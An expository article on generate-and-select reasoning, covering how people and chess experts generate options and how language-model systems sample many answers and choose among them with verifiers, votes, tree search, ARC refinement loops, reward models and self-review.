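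This explains an odd result about how people judge probability. The researchers told people that a scene contained a table and asked how likely it was also to contain something whose name begins with C. Mentioning typical examples, such as a chair, raised people's estimates, and mentioning unlikely examples lowered them, although the question covered the same set of objects each time. Someone who samples only a few possibilities will start from the examples in the question and may never get from the unlikely ones to the likely ones, whereas the examples would not affect someone who considered every possibility.

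Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, estimated how many samples people take when they meet something new. They invented 121 variants of noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules, and asked 238 people who had not played them to judge who would win. In the researchers' model, a person imagines a few complete games. At each turn, the imagined player looks one move ahead, scores every available move by how much it helps that player or blocks the opponent, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be picked. With six imagined games per judgement, the model explained 81% of the variation in people's average answers, about as much as any model could, given how much people differ. A model in which players looked about five moves ahead explained 65%, and one in which they moved at random explained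 47%.

When 302 other people played some of the games for the first time, the one-step model also predicted their moves better than the deeper model. The one-step model was less successful in unusual games, such as those where a player who completes a line loses.

Six imagined games is a small number, but each contains many smaller selections. On an empty 10-by-10 board, the model scores 100 squares before its first move. It is unclear whether people do anything like that. They may notice only a few promising squares, or their visual processing may compare many squares at once without their awareness. The model needs about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the deeper model, so the result is strong evidence that beginners don't search extensively, but weaker evidence that they consider only a handful of moves.

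### The first ideas of experts

The American psychologist Gary Klein found in the 1980s that experienced fire commanders rarely compared several plans. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and use it unless something seemed likely to go wrong. This is still a form of generating and selecting, but the commander accepts the first adequate plan instead of looking for the best. Klein and colleagues later studied chess players and found that the first moves they considered were usually good, and much better than random moves.

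In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that people who know a task well should generally pick the first option they think of. They showed handball players a video of an attack, froze it, and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players' earlier ideas tended to be better than their later ones. *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection* reports the same pattern in children, who thought of only a few options, produced the better ones earlier, and tended to choose the first.

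In chess, whether players' first ideas are better than their later ones appears to depend on skill. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, asked 34 players, including grandmasters, to choose a move immediately, then name other candidates, and finally pick the best. Players thought of about three moves per position, and quality declined from the first to the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players who were mostly somewhat weaker. Their first moves were not clearly better than their later ones.

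The weaker players' immediate choices were nevertheless no worse than the choices they made after listing alternatives. Asking for an immediate choice comes close to removing the selector and keeping the generator, so the result suggests that selection added little. But the test used only four positions, and one of them had six good moves, so neither a better first idea nor a better final choice could make much difference there. Players also did worse under time pressure in tactical positions, where one precise move may decide the game, so deliberation probably matters more in those positions.

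In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, in work later published in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. Grandmasters and ordinary tournament players both considered around four first moves and about 35 positions in all, to a similar depth, but the grandmasters chose better moves. De Groot had expected the best players to search more. His results fit both Dreyfus's idea that experts focus on what matters and Newell and Simon's theory that they recognise familiar patterns.

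De Groot compared players within a narrow range of ability, since even his weaker players were good. Later studies with a wider range found that stronger players do search more deeply. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet gave experts difficult positions and plenty of time, and some of their measures of search were ten times higher than in earlier research. They concluded that experts rely mainly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when they need to. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, likewise link the time players spend on a move to the value of further thinking.

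### How far ahead people plan

Chess is too complicated for researchers to work out exactly how far a person has looked ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game still has about 12 million billion possible positions. Their model of a player gives each position a rough score based on patterns such as three pieces in a row. It extends the most promising line of play, discards moves that look bad, and randomly omits some patterns, as an inattentive person might.

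The researchers adjusted the model to each person's play and found that it predicted about 41% of that person's moves in other positions. The squares the model examined also corresponded fairly well to where people looked. People planned four to six moves ahead by the model's estimate, counting both players' moves. This is probably too high, since the model often continues searching after its choice is in effect settled, and the estimate falls when the model can stop early. The later moves in a plan are also vaguer than the first few.

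The finding that planning depth increases with practice is more reliable than the estimate of the depth itself. Thirty people planned about one move deeper after playing five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. They didn't get better at scoring patterns. The 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with a poorer sense of which patterns mattered, improved at all three.

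These gains are mostly in the selector, because looking ahead and noticing patterns are both ways of judging a move. So practice doesn't only improve the ideas that come to mind. But generating options is easy in this game, because there are at most 36 squares to choose from and all of them are visible, whereas someone deciding how to repair a friendship or prove a theorem has no list of options to start from.

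Better perception may also explain part of the extra depth. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the same patterns that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise these patterns faster and so can evaluate more positions in the same time.

### "Babble and prune"

The best-known version of this idea on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in reasoning and AI, is *babble and prune*, which the writer alkjash described in January 2018. Babbling means producing many rough possibilities with a weak filter, and pruning means applying a stronger filter to find a good one. A Scrabble player with an open M on the board might try MARN, then MARX, then MARK. Each attempt varies the one before, so alkjash compares babbling to a random walk through a network of associations, much as Kolodny did.

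People who read a lot but seldom write may develop a filter so strict that none of their ideas pass it. The account's advice for them is to relax the filter for a while and practise producing ideas. Rhymes and word games help because they replace a person's usual standards with a simple, artificial one.

The evidence that people think this way is mostly introspective, and the account leaves the generator's abilities largely unexplained. One reader objected that random combinations would almost never get through the filter, and that babble must come from matching patterns. Alkjash accepted this as a better description. Another reader suggested that pruning gradually trains the babble, until a skilled person produces good ideas with little need to filter them. If so, an expert's babble already contains the results of years of selection, much as AlphaZero's network contains the results of earlier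 selection.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought alkjash was basically right about how most people think most of the time. But he called babble and prune "a pretty lame algorithm" and argued that people can do better by starting from the constraints on a solution. Someone lost in a maze can try paths and turn back at dead ends, but with a map they may notice that a long wall has only one gap. Every route must pass through that gap, so they now have two smaller mazes and can ignore most of the paths. In a later account of general-purpose search, Wentworth describes repeating this step, using the outline of a solution to set the constraints for smaller problems.

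Whether Wentworth's method is an alternative to generating and selecting depends on how broadly that process is defined. One forum commenter said that a person who keeps the constraints in mind is still babbling, but producing better candidates. Newell and Simon would have agreed, since they counted even a method that goes straight to the answer as search. On that broad definition, Wentworth's method is generate-and-select with a better generator. But if the definition requires several candidates and some rejections, people can sometimes work out an answer without generating and selecting.

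The experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that people can use constraints this way only when they can search memory by the constraint. People imagining they have had dental surgery can search memory for soft foods, which may be why suitability had some effect on what came to mind. They can't search for months by third letter in the same way, because memory doesn't arrange months like that. They could still recite all twelve in order and check each one, but that is a deliberate method they first have to think of using.

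People do generate and select, but usually among very few candidates, so the generator has to produce good ones fairly often. Suppose a person thinks of three options, each with the same independent chance of being good enough. That chance has to be about 21% for the person to have even odds of thinking of at least one good option. If it were one in 1,000, the three would include a good option only 0.3% of the time, and even a perfect selector couldn't make up for that. Most of the skill must then lie in whatever brings the three options to mind, which may itself include a good deal of unconscious selection. A program that can draw 1,000 candidates needs a chance of only about 0.07% per candidate for the same even odds.

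## Sampling many answers from a language model

In 2021, researchers began testing how much sampling many answers could improve a language model's performance without changing its weights. This is close to a direct test of the strong claim.

### Verifiers and votes in school mathematics

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on written solutions to most of them. The trained model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second network, the verifier, learned from these marks to estimate the chance that a solution was right. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

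The largest model, with 175 billion weights, solved about 33% of the test problems with one answer each and about 55% with the verifier. A model with 6 billion weights, paired with a verifier of the same size, slightly outperformed the largest model answering alone, but writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much arithmetic as writing one with the largest model.

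Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected the verifiers were relying on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning.

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced a selection method that needed no training. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer. This raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the same set of school problems. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

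Voting works when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote among 40 samples is then right about nine times in ten. If one wrong answer were more common than the right one, adding samples would make the vote less accurate. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't directly apply to essays.

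Better generators soon made both methods unnecessary for these problems. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, whose training had included the practice problems, solved 92% of the test problems with one answer each.

### AlphaCode's million programs

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) sampled on a much larger scale. It wrote up to a million programs for each competitive programming problem, then narrowed them down in two stages. First, it ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, and contests penalised wrong submissions, so the researchers limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem.

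To choose the ten programs to submit, AlphaCode used a separate model to generate new test inputs. The correct outputs were unknown, but AlphaCode could still group programs that produced the same outputs. It then picked one program from each of the ten largest groups. This is similar to voting on final answers, except that the programs are grouped by their behaviour. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average around the middle of the human contestants.

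Its successor, AlphaCode 2, used a stronger model and needed about 100 programs to match what the first version did with a million. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs from a special version of o1 for each part of a problem and chose among them with elaborate hand-designed rules. This system finished around the middle of the contestants. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with about 1,000 programs each and a much simpler selection rule, and o3 scored above the threshold for a gold medal.

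### Selecting one step at a time

Best-of-N selection evaluates only finished answers, so it wastes computation on completing attempts that an early mistake has already ruined. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this with Tree of Thoughts, a tree search in which a language model generates and evaluates the steps. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, a solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

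The program asked GPT-4 for possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and listed the numbers left after each one. It then asked GPT-4 whether those numbers would surely, maybe or never make 24. The program kept the five most promising positions and repeated the process until one number remained.

| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved, out of 100 | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with written reasoning | 4 | under 1 cent |
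| Vote among 100 such attempts | 9 | $0.47 |
| 100 such attempts, counting a game as solved if any was right | 49 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one position per step | 45 | not listed |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five positions per step | 74 | $0.74 |

Tree of Thoughts cost about 60% more than 100 separate attempts but solved 50% more games. About 60% of the separate attempts had gone wrong by the end of the first step, so rejecting bad first steps helped.

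The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well. Every solution has exactly three steps, the researchers told the program what counted as a step, and a person can see almost at a glance whether the last few numbers can make 24. An ordinary program can solve any game by trying all 3,888 sequences of operations. Reasoning models have largely replaced such hand-built trees because they can backtrack on their own.

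### Repeated attempts at software repairs

The 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, tested repeated sampling on practical tasks, including SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults from open-source software projects. A model edits the code to fix each fault, and unit tests written for the original repair check the result. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, it produced at least one repair that passed the tests for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each.

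Sampling from a cheap model could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for a total of about $11, while one attempt per fault with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% for about $39.

These results show that one answer can greatly understate what a fixed model can produce. But a programmer facing a new fault doesn't yet have the tests that came with its repair, so the 56% depends on a selector that users would often lack. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, right answers kept appearing, but the available selectors often failed to pick them. Newer models no longer need 250 attempts for many repairs. By late 2025, the best could fix about 80% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500, with one attempt each.

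### Why each further gain costs so much more

AlphaCode's largest version solved 21% of one set of problems when it generated 1,000 programs per problem, 26% with 10,000, 32% with 100,000 and 34% with a million. Many other experiments also found that the score grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a roughly constant number of percentage points.

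The pass@k formula applies to a single problem, but a test contains problems of very different difficulty. With k tries at each problem, a model solves roughly those it has more than a 1/k chance of solving on a single try.

The table compares two imaginary sets of 100 problems, both with an average chance of success of 2.2% per try. In the first set, every problem has that chance. The second has 20 problems with a chance of one in ten, 20 with one in 100, and so on down to 20 with one in 100,000.

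| Tries per problem | Solved if all are equally hard | Solved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 100 | 89 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 93 |

In the second set, the model solves about 20 more problems with each tenfold increase in tries, until few remain. The rate of progress soon depends on the hardest problems. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tries, more than half of the newly solved problems have a chance of one in 10,000 or less of being solved on a single try.

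Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the general relationship in 2025. If the number of problems with a very low chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1), then after many tries

share of problems still unsolved ≈ C × k^(−b)

where C is a constant. If b is 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many tries. With a fallible selector, the score can even fall, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues beyond about 400 solutions per problem.

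A model's average accuracy doesn't show how much it will gain from sampling. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) measured the gain from best-of-64 for 56 combinations of model, training method and subject. They predicted the ranking of the gains well (correlation 0.90) from four simple measurements, including how early the first right answer appeared and how much agreement between answers varied from problem to problem. But an earlier version of their predictor failed when they held out all the programming results, so the pattern in one subject may not carry over to another.

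### Thousands of programs for one ARC puzzle

The longest public trial of generate-and-select with language models used the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Two people solved 97% and 98% of the private test puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest.

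Most early entrants searched without language models. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes how they listed short programs systematically and looked for one that reproduced the examples. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the puzzles this way.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used GPT-4o as the generator. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs, which a computer ran on the example grids. Greenblatt's system picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o where their outputs were wrong, and collected about 3,000 revisions. The system then chose its answer by a vote among the programs that fitted the examples. GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered the puzzles directly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists Greenblatt's system on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with a score of 43% and a cost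 of $40,000.

Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs until it levelled off. Greenblatt estimated that each doubling added about three percentage points. His system solved about 50% of the public test puzzles, so reaching 85% at that rate would have taken about 26 million programs per puzzle, even if the score had never levelled off.

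Jeremy Berman, a software engineer, used far fewer programs later that year. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he describes a loop modelled on evolution:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of programs.
2. A computer scores each program by how many example grids it gets completely right, then by how many individual cells are correct.
3. The best programs become parents, and the model writes revised versions of them.
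4. The loop repeats until a program fits every example or the budget runs out.
5. The two best programs produce the two answers that the rules allow.

Keeping only the top-scoring programs could discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve the first two examples and one solves only the third, selecting the best ten discards the only program that contains the missing part of the rule. Berman therefore also gave the model groups of parent programs that together solved as many of the examples as possible.

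The system scored 53.6% using up to 500 programs per puzzle, at a cost of $2,900. It was much cheaper than Greenblatt's, but it also used a different model, so the evolutionary loop doesn't account for the whole difference.

Berman tested the loop on 60 easier puzzles. Four generations of 50 programs solved 45 of them, while a single generation of 200 solved 42. A difference of three puzzles is too small to show that evolution beats plain sampling. The first 50 programs had solved 26, so most of the improvement could have come from generating more programs rather than from revising them.

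Berman suggested that artificial general intelligence might emerge from this kind of search. He reasoned that people solve such puzzles by deduction, and that making many educated guesses and searching through them might substitute for it. Later in the same post, he argued against the idea because ARC provides examples for testing a guess but most questions don't, and a verifier that could judge any argument might itself need general intelligence. His argument against the idea is stronger, because the ARC result depended on a check that was fairly reliable and took little compute. Even that check could accept a program that fitted the examples but failed on the new grid.

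### o3 and the effect of a better generator

In December 2024 OpenAI tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model, on the same hidden puzzles. With six samples per puzzle it scored 75.7%, and with 1,024 it scored 87.5%. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and cut failures roughly in half. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how the system combined its samples.

| System | Candidates per puzzle | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost |
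|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's, with GPT-4o (June 2024) | about 8,000 | 43% | $40,000 in total |
| Berman's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (December 2024) | up to 500 | 53.6% | $2,900 in total |
| Early o3 (December 2024) | 6 | 75.7% | about $200 per puzzle |
| Early o3 (December 2024) | 1,024 | 87.5% | about 172 times as much computing |
| Berman's, with Grok 4 (September 2025) | up to 40 | 79.6% | $8.42 per puzzle |

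Six samples from o3 beat thousands of programs from GPT-4o by more than 30 points. Much of the difference came from o3's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. o3 scored higher with 1,024 samples than with six, which is evidence that an outer loop helps. But its high score with only six samples depended on a much better generator, which is evidence for the weak claim.

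Berman's second system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, gives a similar impression. It replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English. Copies of Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, followed each set of instructions on the examples, and a program scored the results. This check was less reliable because a copy could misapply a correct instruction, but plain English allowed rules that are awkward to write as code. The loop added about 13 points to the 66.7% that Grok 4 had scored alone on these puzzles.

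### ARC-AGI-2 and the puzzles' standing in late 2026

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it, which is a lower standard than one person solving them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize has elsewhere put the average human score at 60%. The public version of o3 scored about 3%.

ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many entrants repeatedly generated, tested and revised answers. Two of these loops can be compared directly with the same model working alone. Grok 4 scored about 16% by itself and 29.4% in Berman's loop. The startup Poetiq's system has a model write code, runs and repairs the code, and combines several independent runs (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). With Google's Gemini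 3 Pro, it raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

These are large gains from a fixed generator, but they are imperfect evidence for the strong claim because both loops gave the model information about its errors as well as choosing among its answers. In 2026, Johan Land reached 72.9% for about $39 per puzzle by generating candidates from text, images and code and having a model compare all the reasoning together. The comparing model could sometimes pick out a right answer that a majority vote would have missed.

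Other entrants use search to improve the generator. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, alternates between evolving programs and training the model on what it finds. A program that fails its own puzzle still solves a different one, the puzzle whose answers are the program's outputs, so SOAR can learn from failures as well as successes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set. Because training changes the model's weights, this result doesn't test the strong claim.

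At the other extreme, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses evolutionary search and no neural network. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each, but its generator relies on pattern-matchers that people designed for such puzzles.

By July 2026, models could do well without an outside program choosing among hundreds of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in official tests that exclude custom harnesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model may still have done plenty of trial and error within its own reasoning.

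Systems in the annual contest, which must run offline, improved just as sharply. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC Prize had already introduced a test that penalizes one kind of brute force, trying many actions. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small computer games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the square of a ratio, the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the system takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of a system that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10, and so scores 1%. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch.

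Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra therefore didn't succeed by trying huge numbers of moves in the games. But the scoring counts only actions that change the game, so a model can consider and reject any number of moves in its reasoning without losing points.

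## Choosing an answer without a reliable checker

Most questions don't come with a ready-made test, as ARC puzzles do. This is the main empirical objection to generate-and-select, because generating more candidates doesn't help a system that can't recognise the right one.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 100,000 candidates it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 0.01% of the wrong answers instead, about 10 get through, and about 91% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing a million candidates gives ten times as many accepted answers, both right and wrong, so the percentages stay the same.

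The table shows what percentage of accepted answers are right with better and worse generators.

| Right answers among the candidates | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 1% | Verifier accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 71% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Making the generator right 100 times as often improves the result about as much as cutting the verifier's mistakes to a hundredth. A second verifier can also help. If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of wrong answers get past both. But if both accept the same plausible errors, the second adds little. Exact verification, such as checking a proof in the formal language Lean, avoids this problem.

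### Selecting too hard on a flawed score

Best-of-N relies on scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The winner will usually be a good answer whose error also happened to be in its favour. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, then on average

true quality above average = score above average × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

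With equal variances, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. More selection still improves the answers, though by less than the scores suggest.

Drawing more samples can make the selected answers worse if the score badly overrates some rare kind of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a persuasive fallacy that earns the top score. Ten samples will include such an answer about 1% of the time, 1,000 samples 63% of the time, and 10,000 samples almost always. The pass@k formula gives these probabilities too, but here the extra samples raise the chance of finding an answer that the selector overrates.

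In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used the smaller models to select answers from a language model.

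The researchers described the strength of selection by how far best-of-N moves from the model's ordinary answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N it is

distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. Selection makes the very highest-scoring answers N times as likely as before, which gives the first term. Most winners are a little less extreme than that, which accounts for the subtraction.

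As N grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose at first and then fell. It closely followed the curve

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the distance, and α and β are constants that depend on the selector. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

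The next table applies the formula to an imaginary selector that works best with 100 samples.

| Samples (N) | Distance from the original model | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5 million | 14.4 | about 0% |

In this example, ten samples bring most of the benefit, and further sampling reduces quality slowly. Larger selectors and more training data gave better results, but selectors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, and its true quality peaked at almost the same distance.

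A model scored the "true quality" in this experiment, so the results might differ somewhat if real people judged it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also used a model in place of people, but a much larger one, with 70 billion weights. Their new formula for how performance depends on the strength of selection explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

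### Models as judges of their own answers

Without an outside check, a system can prompt the model to review its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy usually fell when models looked for problems in their first answers and then answered again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
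|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 of the mathematics questions, so its first drop is a difference of eight questions. The other drops are harder to dismiss. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematics answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

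In some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction, a program stopped the reviews as soon as the answer was right. With this help, GPT-4 improved from 95.5% to 97.5%. The program needed access to the right answer to do this, so these studies had used an exact verifier, which self-correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

Other improvements came from poor initial instructions. In one writing task, the model received fuller instructions only when revising. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first request, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

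In one test of debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers over two rounds. The debate used nine answers per problem and got 83.0% of the school problems right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that models can correct themselves if the instructions are neutral and the temperature is zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. The evidence came from four models and six sets of questions, without error bars. Huang and colleagues had already tested Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo at zero temperature with a neutral instruction, which said that the answer might be right or wrong. Accuracy still fell, so those two conditions aren't always enough.

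Later work looked at correction within a single answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors planted partway through their reasoning. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own, because the model probably would not have written it. When a mistake comes from a misunderstanding, the same misunderstanding is likely to affect the review. Some newer systems use a separate component for the review, such as the verifier in Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia.

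### Working with weak and partial checks

One way to use an unreliable verifier is to follow it less strictly. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write solutions one step at a time. One network estimated whether each step was correct, and another whether the solution would end in the right answer. A step that just restates the problem might score 0.99 on the first estimate but 0.3 on the second.

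In the simplest version, the program multiplies the two scores and accepts the step with that probability, here about 30%. If it rejects the step, it draws another. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five complete solutions this way and takes a vote on their final answers.

Across five tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic, a single answer was right 47.9% of the time on average. A vote among 25 answers reached 56.2%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.1%. A stricter search that always kept the steps with the highest correctness scores got only 46.0%, which is worse than no selection. That search improved results in mathematics, which the verifier was trained on, but worsened them in the other subjects.

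The verifier in this experiment was nearly five times the size of the generator. The researchers estimated that, on one set of mathematics problems, the new method used over six times as much computation as the vote among 25 answers. Like any vote, the method also needs short answers that a program can compare.

Even when nobody can reliably check a whole answer, it may be possible to check parts of it. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each question about a medical image. Their program broke the answers into claims, such as which part of the body the image showed, and recorded which answers agreed with each claim. Checking one claim could then count for some answers and against others. In theory, six exact yes-or-no checks can identify the right one of 64 answers, while someone checking whole answers one at a time would need about 60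 checks to be 95% sure of finding it.

In practice, the method did only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points better than a majority vote on four sets of questions, and in two of the four the difference could easily be due to chance. The model that checked individual claims was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The generator also contributed to the errors. In a set of 2,000 expert-level questions, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333, and for 706 of those none of the 16 candidate answers was right.

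A third option is to select by the model's own certainty. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens near the end of each answer, and kept the answer with the least spread. This method needs no second model and no way of comparing answers, so it can apply to designs and long texts as well as numbers.

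In one task, a model had to reproduce the shape in a picture by writing instructions for computer-aided design software. Choosing the design the model was most certain of raised the average overlap with the correct shape from 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Always choosing the best of 128 designs would have raised it to 0.83.

The table compares the results with what a perfect selector would have achieved using the same candidates.

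| Task | Without the new selector | With it | With a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions on medical images (Zhang and colleagues) | 33.4% (majority vote) | 33.8% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics, science and programming (Giannone and colleagues) | 38.8% (one answer) | 44.1% | 66.8% |
| Overlap with the correct shape (Giannone and colleagues) | 0.41 (one design) | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The selectors achieved between about 1% and 19% of the possible improvement. On the mathematics, science and programming tests, a majority vote scored 46.0%, slightly better than choosing by certainty.

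Certainty was a poor guide for choosing among long medical answers. Giannone and colleagues used 100 difficult health questions and had a second model grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. Choosing the most certain answer lowered the score by 1.5%. A confident answer can still leave out something a doctor would want to mention. Certainty was more useful during writing. Repeatedly dropping uncertain partial answers and continuing more certain ones raised the score by 8.7%. Another method improved complex responses by 26.5%, but it used the grading criteria to guide the writing, and a doctor would not have those criteria for a new patient.

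### How far these methods reach

The medical questions already had a reference answer or a list of criteria. The design task had a correct shape to copy, whereas an engineer designing a new part has to balance strength, weight and cost, and may not know the best balance in advance. None of the three experiments tested essays, fiction or strategy.

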